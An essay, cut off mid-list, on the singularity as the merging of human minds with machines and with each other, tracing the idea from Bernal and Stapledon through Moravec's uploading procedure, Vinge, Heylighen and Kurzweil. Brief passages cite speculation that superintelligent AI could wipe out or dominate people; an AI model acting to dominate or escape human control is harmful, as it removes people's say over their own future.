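# Merging minds into one machine: the singularity as shared uploading, and whether it would be good

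## What it means to merge minds into one machine

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which greater-than-human intelligence transforms civilisation in ways people cannot now predict. Most writing about it concerns machines that become smarter than people, but some writers also expect human minds to move onto computers or connect to them, join with artificial intelligence (AI), and eventually form part of one computational structure. Some of these writers think this will happen whether or not anyone plans it, and some think people ought to bring it about. Opponents argue that it could not work, that it would destroy the people who tried it, or that it would be a loss even if it went to plan.

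Journalists sometimes define the singularity as a merger of humans and AI. PC Gamer's *Google's AI visionary says we'll expand intelligence a millionfold by 2045*, an article about the futurist Ray Kurzweil, explains it as "the melding of human consciousness and AI". A Hungarian news item of September 2026, ma.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint*, also follows Kurzweil and describes human and artificial intelligence fusing. Other current uses leave merging out. According to Kahn (2026), in *Welcome to the singularity*, Silicon Valley's leaders believe that the world has entered a turning point at which AI drives change faster than humans can keep up, which could happen without any minds merging.

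### Three schools of the singularity

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky sorted the older meanings of "singularity" into three schools in a short 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which supports his work. He gave each school a modest core claim and a strong one.

Kurzweil belongs to the school of accelerating change. Its core claim is that new technology helps people develop more technology, so change speeds up, and people who judge the future by the pace of their own past will expect too little. The strong claim adds that progress follows smooth curves, usually exponential, so forecasters can predict with fair precision when a given technology will arrive. Neither claim is enough to predict what people will do with the technology.

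The novelist Vernor Vinge, whom Yudkowsky credits with coining the term "singularity", represents the event horizon view. Humans have been the most intelligent beings on the planet for a hundred thousand years. On this view, technology will soon improve on human intelligence, through AI or devices that connect brains to computers, and the resulting future will differ in kind from anything before it. The strong version holds that nobody can foresee anything about a world run by superhuman minds, just as a person would have to play at Deep Blue's level to know where the chess computer would move. If that is true, nobody can predict that those minds will merge.

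An intelligence explosion, the third of Yudkowsky's schools and his own, is a feedback loop, described by the statistician I. J. Good in 1965, in which smarter minds are better at designing still smarter minds. The strong claim is that each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size. If the average is 0.9, one improvement leads to 0.9 more, then 0.81, and so on, and the total, including the first, approaches ten. If the average is 1.1, each round is bigger than the one before, and growth continues until it meets physical limits.

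Yudkowsky illustrated the loop with people who use brain interfaces to design better brain interfaces, so human enhancement has a place in this school. The loop requires smarter designers, but they don't have to share a mind. Forethought's newer *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* leaves the human brain out of the loop altogether. It describes explosions in which AI improves software alone, software and chip technology, or software, chip technology and chip production.

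Yudkowsky complained that people mix the schools together. He thought their core claims support one another but their strong claims conflict. For example, extending today's computing trends to 2099 contradicts both Vinge's claim of unpredictability and the sudden surge of an intelligence explosion. None of these claims, core or strong, entails that separate minds will become one, so the merger needs its own argument.

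Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for the think tank Sapience Project, came closer to including merging in the definition. He concluded that all careful accounts share three features (superintelligence, acceleration and a break in history) but describe two very different events. In one, artificial minds overtake people, who may not survive. In the other, people themselves become superintelligent through "the merger of our biology with technology". Even in the second event, a person merges with a machine, so somebody with a powerful implant would have merged with technology in Eden's sense while their mind remained as separate from other people's as before.

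### Uploading, interfaces, bodies and functionalism

Four terms recur throughout the dispute.

Uploading means moving or copying a human mind from the brain to a computer, and the resulting mind is called an upload. No one has uploaded a person, but the usual technical proposal is whole brain emulation, in which a computer model reproduces the causal workings of a particular brain closely enough to behave as that brain would.

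A brain-computer interface is a device that reads signals from a brain, sends signals into it, or both. It leaves the brain in place, so it is a separate route towards merging from uploading, and early forms already exist.

Embodiment is a mind's dependence on having a body and acting in its surroundings. People disagree about how strong this dependence is. If it is weak, an upload might work with a simulated body or none. Otherwise, a model of the brain alone would leave out part of what made the mind work.

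Most confidence in uploading rests on functionalism, the view that a mind depends on how its parts are organised and interact, whatever they are made of. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter accepts a functionalist theory of identity and is therefore confident that uploading, slow or fast, preserves both the person and consciousness. Functionalism gives less reason for confidence about merging. A functionalist expects a person to survive a faithful upload because it keeps the organisation of the original mind, whereas wiring two minds together changes the organisation of both.

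### Three senses of "one structure"

Suppose two people, Ana and Ben, upload to the same data centre. Ana wants to spend her time composing music and Ben wants to play chess. They are now in one machine in some sense, and which sense matters a great deal.

The weakest form of merging is shared hardware, in which many separate minds run on one computer. Ana remembers learning to swim in a cold lake, Ben remembers a quarrel with his brother, and if either wants to know about the other's past, they have to ask. Their interests, such as her music and his chess, also stay separate. If Ana wishes to leave, an operator can copy her file to another data centre, start it there and delete the old one, and Ben may notice nothing except a slower reply. Whether the Ana who wakes up there is the same person is a hard question, but uploading had already raised it. Their minds are no closer than those of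 two people who use the same email provider. However, a power cut stops both, and neither can leave if the operator refuses. *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* (Torres, 2026), a critical article in The Nation, includes the question of who will own the computers on which digital minds exist, which matters even when minds share only hardware.

Linked minds exchange thoughts or memories directly through a channel but keep their own aims and points of view. If Ana and Ben were linked, Ana could recall Ben's quarrel, perhaps with some of his anger, and know that it was his. In *When Two Become One*, a paper on the medical ethics of connected brains, Zohny and Savulescu call such a couple a "harmonized pair". They list eight factors that determine how far the two have merged: how much thinking they share, how much felt experience they share, the bandwidth of the channel, how long and how stably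 it runs, how far each can control what passes through it, how much each relies on the other's mental contents, whether they regard themselves as one being, and how quickly they merged. Linked minds can therefore range from two people in brief contact, as in a telephone call, to a lasting couple who keep nothing private from each other.

Linked partners would have to negotiate over shared memories. Ana may want to tell a friend about an experience that Ben considers private, though she felt it as fully as he did. Zohny and Savulescu think ordinary ethics can handle this, since people who live through the same event already have such disputes. The threat to each partner's own aims seems more serious. A partner who can send signals into another mind can nudge it, and the victim may take the altered feelings for her own. One mind might also come to dominate what the pair does and lock the other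 out. Zohny and Savulescu also consider a case in which one partner wants to stay connected and the other wants a "divorce", and they see no reason why anyone should have to go on sharing experiences. Ana can therefore close the channel, but she can't easily get rid of what she has already absorbed from Ben, and if she has come to rely on his memory for half of what she knows, she will lose that knowledge when she leaves.

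In the strongest sense of merging, there is a single mind with one store of memory and one set of aims. Zohny and Savulescu call this a "singular duo". The mind in the data centre now remembers both the lake and the quarrel as its own past. It may still like music and chess, but it chooses between them as one person chooses how to spend an evening. Ana and Ben are no longer separate people who could argue or leave. An engineer might split the mind in two again, but each half could have a claim to all of the memories, and nothing guarantees that either would resemble Ana or Ben.

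Writers disagree about how the second condition turns into the third. Sotala and Valpola (2012), in *Coalescing Minds*, describe a range of connections between brains, from improved communication to one merged mind, and Zohny and Savulescu also treat merging as a matter of degree. The neuroscientist Christof Koch expects a sudden change. In a debate transcribed by Mind Matters (2025), he imagined joining his brain to that of the neurosurgeon Michael Egnor, fibre by fibre. At first Koch would still be himself, except that he would see what Egnor saw. Past some threshold in the number of fibres, one conscious mind with four hemispheres and two mouths would replace both men.

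Egnor replied that two brains are already joined in nature, in the conjoined twins Krista and Tatiana Hogan, whose brains connect at the thalamus, a relay deep inside the brain. According to Zohny and Savulescu, each twin can report what the other's eyes see and locate a touch on the other's body, and Krista dislikes some foods when Tatiana eats them. The case is weak evidence against Koch because the connection between the twins may fall below his threshold. Koch is also counting streams of consciousness, and their number need not match the number of aims. A merged Ana and Ben might have one stream of consciousness and still be torn between two plans for the afternoon.

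### Living on in the cloud, or dissolving into it

People who favour merging do not all want the same one of these outcomes. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, an essay on physics and free will, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2013) asked what might become of humans once AIs had improved themselves to the limits of physics. The AIs might wipe people out or keep them as pets. People might instead upload to a computer cloud, each to live for billions of years in their own simulated paradise, or they might merge their consciousnesses into an AI hive mind, "losing their individual identities but becoming part of something unimaginably greater".

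Aaronson was posing questions rather than reporting a disagreement among believers, but the last two futures appeal to opposite wishes. People who hope for the paradise want much more of their own lives and need only shared hardware, while people who hope for the hive mind are willing to stop having lives of their own. The two are easy to confuse. In the introduction to the same essay, Aaronson himself asks whether our descendants will upload themselves "into a digital hive-mind", as though uploading and merging were one step.

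Well-known advocates mostly describe merging as something an individual does, though their aims differ. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told The New Yorker in 2016 that he would love to have his brain uploaded into the cloud, as Torres recounts. In a 2017 blog post he presented merging as the alternative to fading away after humans have built their digital successors. He has also suggested that it might begin with close friendship with a chatbot, which is not a merger in any of the three senses. Elon Musk wants to keep up with machines, and the philosopher Susan Schneider quotes him in Nautilus' *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (2019) on how people can escape being outmoded through "some sort of merger of biological intelligence and machine intelligence". Kurzweil speaks of expansion. Ana could pursue any of these aims without Ben and without giving up being Ana.

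Torres, who opposes the whole programme, argues that uploads could share memories and personality traits at the click of a button, so the boundaries between them would become porous and everyone would meld into a hive mind. The ability to share would make linked minds possible, but Ana and Ben would become a single mind only if they had a reason to keep the channel open until nothing separate remained. Uploading alone does not give them that reason, though competition or affection might.

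### Four questions

Fortune's *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), a collection of short statements, includes the heading "Can we merge our brains with AI? Should we?" Under it, Kurzweil says that people have already put language into machines and that people are human because they expand how they think. This is a reason to welcome a merger, but it has little bearing on whether one is possible. Schneider raises a different question in her statement, which comes from her Nautilus essay. She supposes for the sake of argument that microchips could replace the parts of the brain responsible for consciousness, but warns that after too many changes "the person who remains may not even be you". The dispute involves at least four questions, including the two in the heading.

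Whether minds can merge is partly an engineering question and partly a philosophical one, and the answer depends on what "merge" means. Running two minds on shared hardware requires only that uploading work for both. Linking minds might not require uploading if interfaces between living brains become good enough. Becoming a single mind requires two sets of memories and aims to combine into something coherent, which nobody has shown to be possible for any pair of minds, in brains or in software.

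A merger could work technically even if none of the people who agreed to it survived. Zohny and Savulescu distinguish psychological connectedness, the direct links between a person's memories, intentions and traits, from psychological continuity, a chain of overlapping links over time. A sudden merger could break the direct links but keep the chain intact, which they regard as a kind of death of the earlier identity. A gradual merger might preserve both. On this view, it could matter a good deal to Ana and Ben whether they merge in an afternoon or over twenty years.

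Another question is whether a merger can be avoided. *Can Intelligence Explode?* asks more generally how much freedom people have to shape a singularity and whether evolutionary forces can be beaten. Musk's argument about being outmoded is similar, since it rests on what will happen to people who don't merge. Such arguments can be sound without giving any reason to welcome a merger. If Ana has to link her mind to Ben's to keep her job, that is evidence of pressure on her, but not evidence about whether linked life is better. Ana may also be able to refuse for herself but unable to stop everyone else from merging.

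The answers to the other questions do not determine whether a merger would be good. Hutter is confident that uploads survive, but he deliberately declines to say whether such futures are desirable. He asks whether "we" in that question would mean all humans or whichever species or government is dominant at the time. Whether someone survives a merger does not settle whether it is good for them. Zohny and Savulescu allow that losing one's identity in a rapid merger need not always be a harm, if a person may freely choose it as some people choose euthanasia. Conversely, Ana could survive a link with Ben in perfect health and spend the rest of a very long life under his control.

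## Imagined group minds and the first uploading proposals, 1929 to 1988

Writers imagined group minds decades before anyone called the arrival of superhuman intelligence a singularity. They disagreed about whether a person could keep a life of their own inside a group mind or would disappear into it.

### Bernal's compound minds

J. D. Bernal was an Irish crystallographer and, according to *Worldly Devils* (2015), a committed Marxist with great faith in rational thought and radical technology. In *The World, the Flesh & the Devil*, his short 1929 book about the far future, he begins by imagining that sooner or later an eminent physiologist will break his neck, or wear out his body beyond repair, and have to give up either his body or his life. Surgeons could keep the brain alive on fresh blood, as experimenters had already done with a dog. But a brain with no contact with the world would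 be as good as dead, so the surgeons would also have to attach its nerves to electrical devices that carry messages in and out.

Bernal thought this emergency measure might become the regular end of an ordinary life. A person would spend sixty to a hundred and twenty years in the body, a "larval" stage he considered suitable for dancing, poetry and love-making. After a long and rather unpleasant operation, the person would be a brain in a short, rigid cylinder, with an artificial heart and lungs, periscopes and microscopes to see through, and mechanical limbs.

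If surgeons can connect a nerve in such a brain to an electrical device, they can also connect it, by wire or radio, to a cell in another person's brain. Bernal expected people to use these links at first to pass thoughts to each other while working together. Over time the links would become permanent, and the minds would function as one "dual or multiple organism".

Bernal thought individuals would last inside the compound mind because connections within a brain would be denser than connections between brains. Each brain would mostly develop on its own and contact the others for some common purpose. The compound is therefore a case of linked minds, though a borderline one, because its members share their memories.

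Bernal saw two great gains. One was that a compound could live indefinitely, while a single brain in a cylinder might live three hundred or a thousand years. New members would replace the dying ones, whose memories and feelings would pass almost completely into the common stock. If Ana and Ben belonged to such a compound and Ana died, the others would still remember her cold lake. Whether Ana herself would have survived is less clear, because the compound is what continues. Bernal anticipated the objection that this might look like a mere way of cheating death, and replied that each brain would feel itself part of the whole more completely than any religious fanatic does. That explains why Ana might not mind dying, but it doesn't show that she would survive.

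The other gain is an end to isolation. People's individuality now stops them from reaching into another mind, however hard they try, but in the compound "feeling would truly communicate itself". But Bernal expected a hierarchy to develop among the members, with some minds specialising in sensing and others looking after the working of the rest.

In a later chapter, Bernal was less sure that the individual would survive. He wrote that such close communication would impair "the very existence of the ego", and that members would have to balance their own personalities with the corporate one. He wondered whether compounds would keep combining until only one intelligence remained, or multiply and come into conflict. He thought distances in space seemed to favour conflict, though better communications might change that. He also pointed out that the human mind had always evolved with a body, so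 altering the body would change the mind in ways nobody could predict. He thought people would probably do it anyway, at the risk of wrecking the whole organism.

Bernal thought engineers could replace the brain's cells with synthetic parts without breaking the continuity of consciousness. This came close to uploading, though he never proposed copying a mind onto a computer. He speculated that humanity might eventually become atoms scattered through space that communicate by radiation, and that consciousness might vanish.

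Bernal gave his scheme, or something like it, "about an even chance" of happening, and guessed that only about ten per cent of the world's population, made up of scientists, technicians and like-minded people, would change themselves. The rest, at peace and well fed, might leave these useful fanatics alone until it was too late to stop them. If the two groups then found that they could not share a planet, the changed would reduce the numbers of the unchanged "in self-defense". Or the changed might move into space and keep the Earth as "a human zoo", managed so well that its inhabitants would not know they were being observed.

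Bernal took two objections to this forecast seriously. Scientists would find it hard to become a separate caste, because science depends on a growing number of outside workers and draws its talent from every class. The scientists of his own day would also have been shocked by the idea of abandoning the rest of mankind. He believed that both obstacles would weaken as scientific institutions grew rich enough to run their largest experiments without consulting anyone else. People in his future could therefore refuse to change, but they would have no say in whether others did.

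### Union that keeps the person, or strengthens it

In *Last and First Men* (1930), the English novelist Olaf Stapledon imagined group minds that form by telepathy. The novel is a future history of humankind, told from Neptune some two billion years from now by one of the Last Men, humanity's final descendants. In one episode researchers build an artificial super-brain, but it is a single large mind from the start, not a union of existing minds. The group mind comes near the end, in a part headed "A Racial Awakening". The Last Men live in small groups whose members can join telepathically into one mind, and on rare occasions the whole species does so. During the union each member experiences the life of the whole as their own, and afterwards they return to their separate lives.

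In Stapledon's *Star Maker* (1937), an Englishman's mind leaves his body, travels among the stars and joins the minds of other travellers, until he can narrate as "we" as well as "I". Whole worlds, and eventually galaxies, later form minds in the same way. In both novels, linked minds can act for a time as a single mind while remaining individuals. The Last Men have an advantage over Bernal's brains because they regularly leave the union.

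Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit and palaeontologist, made a stronger claim in *The Phenomenon of Man*, written between 1938 and 1940 and published in 1955, the year he died. He described evolution as rising from matter to life, then to human thought, and finally converging on what he called the Omega Point. *The Cosmo-Mystic* quotes him calling it an "ultimate centre of personality and consciousness" and explains that he identified it with Christ. The book's epilogue, *The Christian Phenomenon* (Teilhard de Chardin, 1955), presents Christianity as the completion of this process. The union he described does not involve machines or surgery.

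Teilhard insisted that people would remain distinct persons when Omega, the centre he envisaged, gathered up every mind. In a passage that the Dialogue Institute's *Teilhard* reproduces, he argues that a conscious universe could not become concentrated without gathering each consciousness along with everything it is conscious of. Each one, he says, stays conscious of itself, and becomes "still more itself" and more distinct from the others as it approaches Omega. He derived this from a general rule, "union differentiates", which he applied to the cells of a body, the members of a society and the elements of a spiritual synthesis.

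The rule is plausible for cells. As a body develops, nerve cells and liver cells grow less alike, but they also lose the ability to live alone and have no part in deciding what the body does. Bernal's hierarchy of minds would also satisfy the rule, including the members whose task was to look after the others. So the parts of a union can become more distinct without becoming more fully persons. Teilhard also had to assume that this union joins persons at their centres, which he based more on his theology than on biology. Omega resembles the closest form of linked minds. Of these writers, only Teilhard says outright that merging strengthens individuality.

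### Asimov's last fusion

In Isaac Asimov's 1956 story *The Last Question*, people disappear into a computer, and the narrator approves. The story opens in 2061, when two half-drunk technicians ask a giant computer whether anyone could reverse the running-down of the universe. The computer replies that it does not have enough data to answer. Over the next ten trillion years, people ask its successors the same question and get the same reply.

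In Asimov's story, humanity changes between one asking of the question and the next. For a long time, people are individuals who consult a machine. Later, their immortal bodies lie in suspension on planets while their minds roam through space. Two of these minds, Zee Prime and Dee Sub Wun, meet, compare galaxies and part as strangers. Later still, the minds of a trillion trillion trillion bodies have "freely melted one into the other", and Asimov calls them all Man. Man is still separate from the computer and has to ask it questions and wait for answers. When the stars have gone out, Man's minds fuse with the computer one by one, and each body loses its mental identity in a way that was "somehow not a loss but a gain".

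That is a single mind in the strongest sense, with individuality lost. Asimov never explains what anyone gains. Soon after the last fusion, the computer, now called AC, works out how to reverse the decay, and the narrator remarks that there is no man left to tell. If people had survived inside AC, they would presumably have known the answer when it did. The final scene, in which AC creates a new universe with the words "Let there be light", could suggest that humanity lives on in AC, but AC might have done that without absorbing anybody. People fuse with AC when the universe has nothing else left to offer them, so the story has little bearing on whether they should do it while they still have lives to give up.

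### Good's explosion, which needs no merger

I. J. Good developed his idea of an intelligence explosion during the same years. The mathematician John von Neumann had already come close to it in 1949 lectures quoted in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser 2012). He reasoned that machines below a certain level of complexity can build only simpler machines, while those above it can each build something more complex than themselves, and the process can become "explosive". Good first described an explosion of machine design in 1959 and gave the argument its best-known form in a 1965 paper. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, credits that paper with the basic argument for a singularity, which runs as follows.

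1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. Those machines could design better ones again, so an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind.

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make, provided that the machine is "docile enough to tell us how ...". Vinge kept this condition when he quoted the passage in *Technological Singularity*. In the full paragraph, which flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* reproduces, Good then complains that hardly anyone outside science fiction makes this point.

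The move from the third step to the fourth is the weak one, because the explosion dies out if each improvement leads on average to less than one more. Even if the move holds, no step involves human minds joining anything, and people only build the first machine. In the abstract of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) says that machines will design all the later machines and declines to guess what principles they will use.

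He did expect the machines to merge with each other. In an earlier essay, *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) argued that it would be economical for them to communicate and act as one, since human committees have to rely on slow speech. He thought that if the links between them were close enough, whether they counted as one machine or many would be "a matter of definition". He imagined an American and a Russian machine meeting at a summit and deciding to connect themselves into one, and he wanted the United Nations to control the result. He guessed that all this would happen by 1978. If machine intelligence turned out to have a limit, he placed his hopes in specially bred human geniuses, and he did not mention wiring people into the machines.

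### Moravec's surgeon and the trade in memories

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, accepted that machines would overtake people but found the prospect depressing. He thought a long life would lose much of its point if people had to spend it listening to machines explain their discoveries in baby-talk. Moving a human brain into a robot body would not help, because the brain's intelligence would still be limited. In *Mind Children* (1988), he therefore proposed a way to move the mind out of the brain. *After Life* (Moravec, 1989), an article adapted from the book, describes the procedure in detail.

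The patient lies awake on an operating table beside a computer that has no program. A robot surgeon opens the skull and places a hand fitted with microscopic instruments on the brain. The instruments scan the top few millimetres and record the signals passing between the neurons. The surgeon uses these measurements, and a thorough knowledge of how brains work, to write a program that models this layer. The program receives the same inputs as the living tissue, and the surgeon adjusts it until its outputs match the tissue's almost perfectly.

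Next the patient tests the program by holding down a button, which makes electrodes in the hand override the tissue and send the program's output to the neighbouring parts of the brain. The patient presses and releases the button several times and should notice no difference. Once they are satisfied, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, removes the overridden layer of tissue, and moves down to the next one. At the end the skull is empty and the whole mind runs on the computer. The surgeon withdraws the hand, the abandoned body dies, and after a moment of darkness the patient wakes up in a new body of their choice.

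*Dualism Through Reductionism* (Moravec, 1986) describes an earlier version that replaces the brain in clumps of about a hundred neurons. It follows the same principle of matching a small part, testing it, swapping it and repeating. The button can't settle everything, since a patient whose brain receives exactly the same signals will report no difference in any case. Philosophers have argued at length over what such a test could show.

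Moravec also estimated the computing power needed to run a mind. The retina sends about a million signals to the brain ten times a second. A program needs at least a hundred instructions to compute each signal, so matching the retina takes about a billion instructions per second. The brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina but 100,000 times its volume. Moravec chose a factor of 10,000 as a compromise, which gives ten trillion instructions per second for the whole brain. The cost of computing had been falling a thousandfold every twenty years, and at that rate a personal computer would reach this level in about forty years, around 2029. The factor of 10,000 is little better than a guess, and the estimate doesn't include the computing power needed to scan a brain.

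So far the patient has a computer to themselves. Moravec then gets to merging through copying. An uploaded mind can make copies of itself that have separate adventures, and it should be possible to combine their memories later, with labels showing which body each event happened to. If that works for two copies of Ana, he reasoned, it should work for Ana and Ben, who could give each other selected memories, skills and attitudes. This inference is quick, because Ana and Ben, unlike two copies of Ana when they start out, may store memories differently, and somebody would then have to translate.

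At this stage Ana and Ben are linked minds, and either could stop trading, though Moravec thought they would find it hard to. No mind could hold all of civilisation's knowledge, so everybody would have to choose what to hold at any one time. Other people would often offer better skills, and the incentive to swap one's own for theirs would be "overwhelming". In the long run people would remember mostly things that had happened to others. Identity would lose its present meaning as fragments of minds combined, separated and recombined, some in large groups and some in long isolation. In the 1986 version, Moravec expected "larger, communal egos" to replace the individual. Both versions then describe absorbing the minds of whales and elephants, merging with any alien civilisation that has done the same, and perhaps turning the universe into one thinking entity.

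People lose their individuality here without deciding to give it up. Each trade makes sense to the person making it, but after enough trades no distinct individual remains. This conflicts with the purpose of the surgery, which was to give people the advantages of machines "without loss of personal identity". Moravec held that a person is a pattern and survives if the pattern does. But he also accepted that two copies of a person become different people once they have lived apart for long enough. By that standard, a mind that has exchanged most of its memories for other people's is no longer the person who had the surgery.

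## How the singularity came to include merging with machines, 1993 to 2005

Moravec reached the merging of minds by way of surgery and uploading. Vinge, a mathematician and computer scientist as well as a novelist, made room for it within the idea of the singularity. In *Technological Singularity*, which he presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993, he listed four ways in which greater-than-human intelligence might arise:

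- Engineers build computers that are "awake" and more intelligent than people.
- A large computer network and its users "wake up" together as a superhuman entity.
- Interfaces become so intimate that the people using them count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists improve the human intellect directly.

Any one of these routes would be enough, so Vinge's singularity could happen without any human mind merging with a machine or another mind. All but the biological route depend on better computer hardware, which had improved steadily for decades. Vinge said he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030.

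### Amplifying people instead of replacing them

Vinge called the network and interface routes intelligence amplification, and thought they were very likely much easier than building an AI from scratch. The human brain already contains evolution's solutions to the hardest problems, so engineers could add to a working mind without first understanding all of it. He thought amplification had already begun, mostly without its developers recognising it, and that a person with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test. He suggested letting teams of humans and computers into chess tournaments, and designing software for group work as though the group were a "combination organism".

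Wiring a brain directly to a computer looked harder. Vinge thought that even 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke patients, and that surgeons might not have to choose the exact neurons for so slow a link, because people learn so flexibly. A link to the optic nerve might carry about a million bits per second, but it would require detailed knowledge of how vision works and an enormous web of precisely placed electrodes. Adding a new high-speed pathway to the brain would be harder still, and he warned that just sticking a grid of receivers into a brain "certainly won't do it". The grid might work if it were there while the brain was forming, though this would not help adults, so he proposed experiments on animal embryos.

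Vinge had hoped to find that amplification was clearly safer than AI, since it would let people take part in the transformation, but he could not conclude that it was. He thought amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite", whose members had inherited a tendency, millions of years old, to treat competition as deadly. A mind built from scratch might lack that tendency and turn out more benign. He was sure only that amplification deserved consideration and might give people more options. He did not think they could opt out of the singularity altogether, because every advance in automation brings such an economic, military or even artistic advantage that a government that banned it would only ensure that somebody else got it first.

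In the last part of the essay, Vinge supposed that everything went well and that humans became their own successors, able to live as long as the universe. He wrote that a mind that stayed the same size would look "more like a repeating tape loop than a person" after a few thousand years. It would have to grow, and might then feel little kinship with the person it had started as. Superhuman minds would also communicate far faster than speech allows. Vinge asked what happens when "pieces of ego can be copied and merged", and when self-awareness can grow or shrink to fit the problem. If Ana and Ben merged to do a job and then separated, it would be hard to say how many people had done it, or whom to blame if it went wrong. He suspected that good and evil would no longer be the right terms, because they are based on the idea of isolated minds with limited communication between them.

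He tentatively suggested that there might be rules for telling self from others by the bandwidth of the connection between them. Bernal had relied on a similar idea when he expected individuals to last inside his compound minds. But bandwidth can't be the whole rule, because a person watching television takes in a great deal of information without becoming part of the broadcaster. It also matters what information passes through the connection, whether it flows both ways, and whether the person at either end can refuse it.

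### Which singularity would people want?

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson collected comments on Vinge's idea from writers and researchers, several of whom asked what sort of singularity people should hope for. The philosopher Nick Bostrom pointed out that this question makes sense only if people can foresee something of the result, since otherwise they would have no reason to steer towards one version of it. He thought they could, because the values of the first superintelligence's creators would largely determine what followed, provided they made no serious mistake.

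The novelist David Brin had never found much appeal in the idea that everyone will combine in one enormous being, an idea he associated with Teilhard and with Asimov's later fiction. He disliked the standard version, in which this being absorbs all individuals and "proceeds to think just one thought at a time". (Teilhard himself denied that Omega would absorb anyone.) In his novel *Earth*, Brin had tried a version in which people remain individuals while contributing to a new layer of planetary consciousness, and he cheerfully admitted that this was having our cake and eating it. His complaint is partly about taste, but it also has a practical side, since a being with one train of thought cannot try out billions of ideas at once, as billions of people thinking separately can.

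Alexander Chislenko, another of the commentators, wanted a "free-market Society of Mind" in which agents with many different goals coordinate without coercion. He contrasted it with a "lop-sided and fragile super-Borg", after the cyborgs in *Star Trek* who share a collective mind. But he did not expect his agents to be lasting people. He told readers to junk the idea of a static identity and think of themselves as processes, and he imagined specialised parts assembling temporarily for a purpose. Such a world would always contain many minds, but Ana might not be one of them, so it would not satisfy her if she objects to a single mind because she wants to go on being herself.

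### A global brain without uploading

Vinge said little about how a network and its users might come to think together. Francis Heylighen, a researcher at the Free University of Brussels, gave a much fuller account in *The Global Brain as a New Utopia* (2002). He used "global brain" for the network formed by everyone on the planet together with their computers, stores of knowledge and communication links. In his account, nobody uploads, and everyone keeps their own brain and body. The network as a whole remembers, learns and solves problems, and no person or machine is in charge of it.

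Its memory is the web, where links join related pages much as associations join ideas. It learns by a rule neuroscientists use to explain learning in the brain, in which a connection between two neurons grows stronger when they fire in close succession. Heylighen and his colleague Bollen had applied this rule to web pages in 1996. When the same user visits two pages within a short time, the program strengthens the link between them or creates one. Each page shows only links above a minimum strength, so unused links eventually disappear and the web reorganises itself around what people look for.

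A software agent makes the web "think" by scoring pages that interest its user and passing those scores along the links in proportion to each link's strength. Suppose Ana's agent gives a page about swimming in cold lakes a score of 1. A link of strength 0.5 leads to a page about water temperatures, which scores 0.5, and from there a link of strength 0.4 leads to a page about hypothermia, which scores 0.2. The agent can show Ana the hypothermia page even though she never typed the word, because other people's reading formed the links that lead to it.

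Heylighen relied on something like a market to coordinate what people do. His main example is transport. Each traveller's agent uses her destination and the price she is willing to pay to negotiate a route with the transport system. The system can then send vans where people are waiting and fill empty seats in private cars. A government can add a charge to journeys that rises with the pollution its sensors record, so that the cheapest route for a traveller is also a reasonable one for everybody else. Heylighen thought the same method would work for manufacturing and medical treatment. In *The Global Superorganism*, Heylighen (2007) extended the idea to society as a whole, which he modelled as a living system that controls itself through the market.

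Ana and Ben exchange messages rather than memories, so this is not yet a merger of minds. But Heylighen expected that, in the longer term, brain-computer interfaces would let a person consult the network or order a pizza just by thinking. If these interfaces also carried thoughts between people, the global brain would start to become a network of linked minds.

Heylighen rejected the comparison with the Borg. He argued that the global brain would draw its intelligence from people's different experiences and points of view, so if everybody made the same choices it would be no smarter than one person. He also argued that it could not escape human control, because it would cease to exist if people stopped using it. That is true if everybody stops together, but it gives one person very little power. If Ana's bus, bank and doctor all work through the network, leaving would cut her off from those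 services without shutting the network down.

Heylighen (2013) later went further in *Return to Eden?*, arguing that the superhuman intelligence of the singularity would be spread across all people and their devices rather than sit in a single AI system. He thought it would likely acquire practical versions of four divine attributes within a few decades. It would know everything needed to solve people's problems, be available everywhere, provide any product or service at negligible cost, and aim at the greatest happiness for the greatest number.

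The last attribute is the hardest for the mechanism to produce. A rule that strengthens the links people often follow will strengthen links to gripping falsehoods as readily as links to useful facts. A market responds to what people can pay for as well as to what they need, so somebody has to set the corrections well. Heylighen himself saw some of the danger, and the risks he listed include "psychological parasites" that make people lose touch with reality, failures that cascade through a tightly connected network, the loss of human abilities through passive living, and a conservative backlash.

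The AI researcher Ben Goertzel co-edited the book that included Heylighen's paper. *Dialogue 11.1* (2015), an exchange in the same book, includes a reply, apparently by Goertzel, to a defence of the benevolent global brain. He grants that the scenario is plausible but sees no strong argument that it is particularly likely. He says separate AI systems about as versatile as a person (artificial general intelligence) might "become super-intelligent and dominant" before a flourishing global brain emerged.

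Heylighen's argument from diversity doesn't answer this objection, which is about speed. A varied group can outperform each of its members and still lose to an AI that learns in a day what takes them years, or to a thousand copies of that AI working together. Goertzel himself was more hopeful in a later book. He expected early general AI systems to join groups of humans in a global brain, and he expected this global brain, "rather than any individual AGI software system", to become superintelligent. People might then change slowly enough to feel that they were becoming a new kind of humanity. But if separate AIs become dominant first, people may have no say in whether a global brain exists for them to join.

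### Kurzweil's six epochs

Vinge treated merging as one way a singularity might begin, but Kurzweil made it central. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) described the singularity as a period in which technology changes so fast, and with such deep effects, that human life will be "irreversibly transformed". He also called it the culmination of the merger between human thinking and technology. He placed this in a history of the universe with six epochs, each using the information processing of the one before to create something new.

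1. Physics and chemistry: atoms and molecules hold information in their structure.
2. Biology: DNA stores the instructions for building organisms.
3. Brains: animals store and process information in patterns of neurons.
4. Technology: people build devices that store and process information outside the brain.
5. The merger of technology and human intelligence: the knowledge in human brains combines with the speed, capacity and easy sharing of machines. The singularity begins here.
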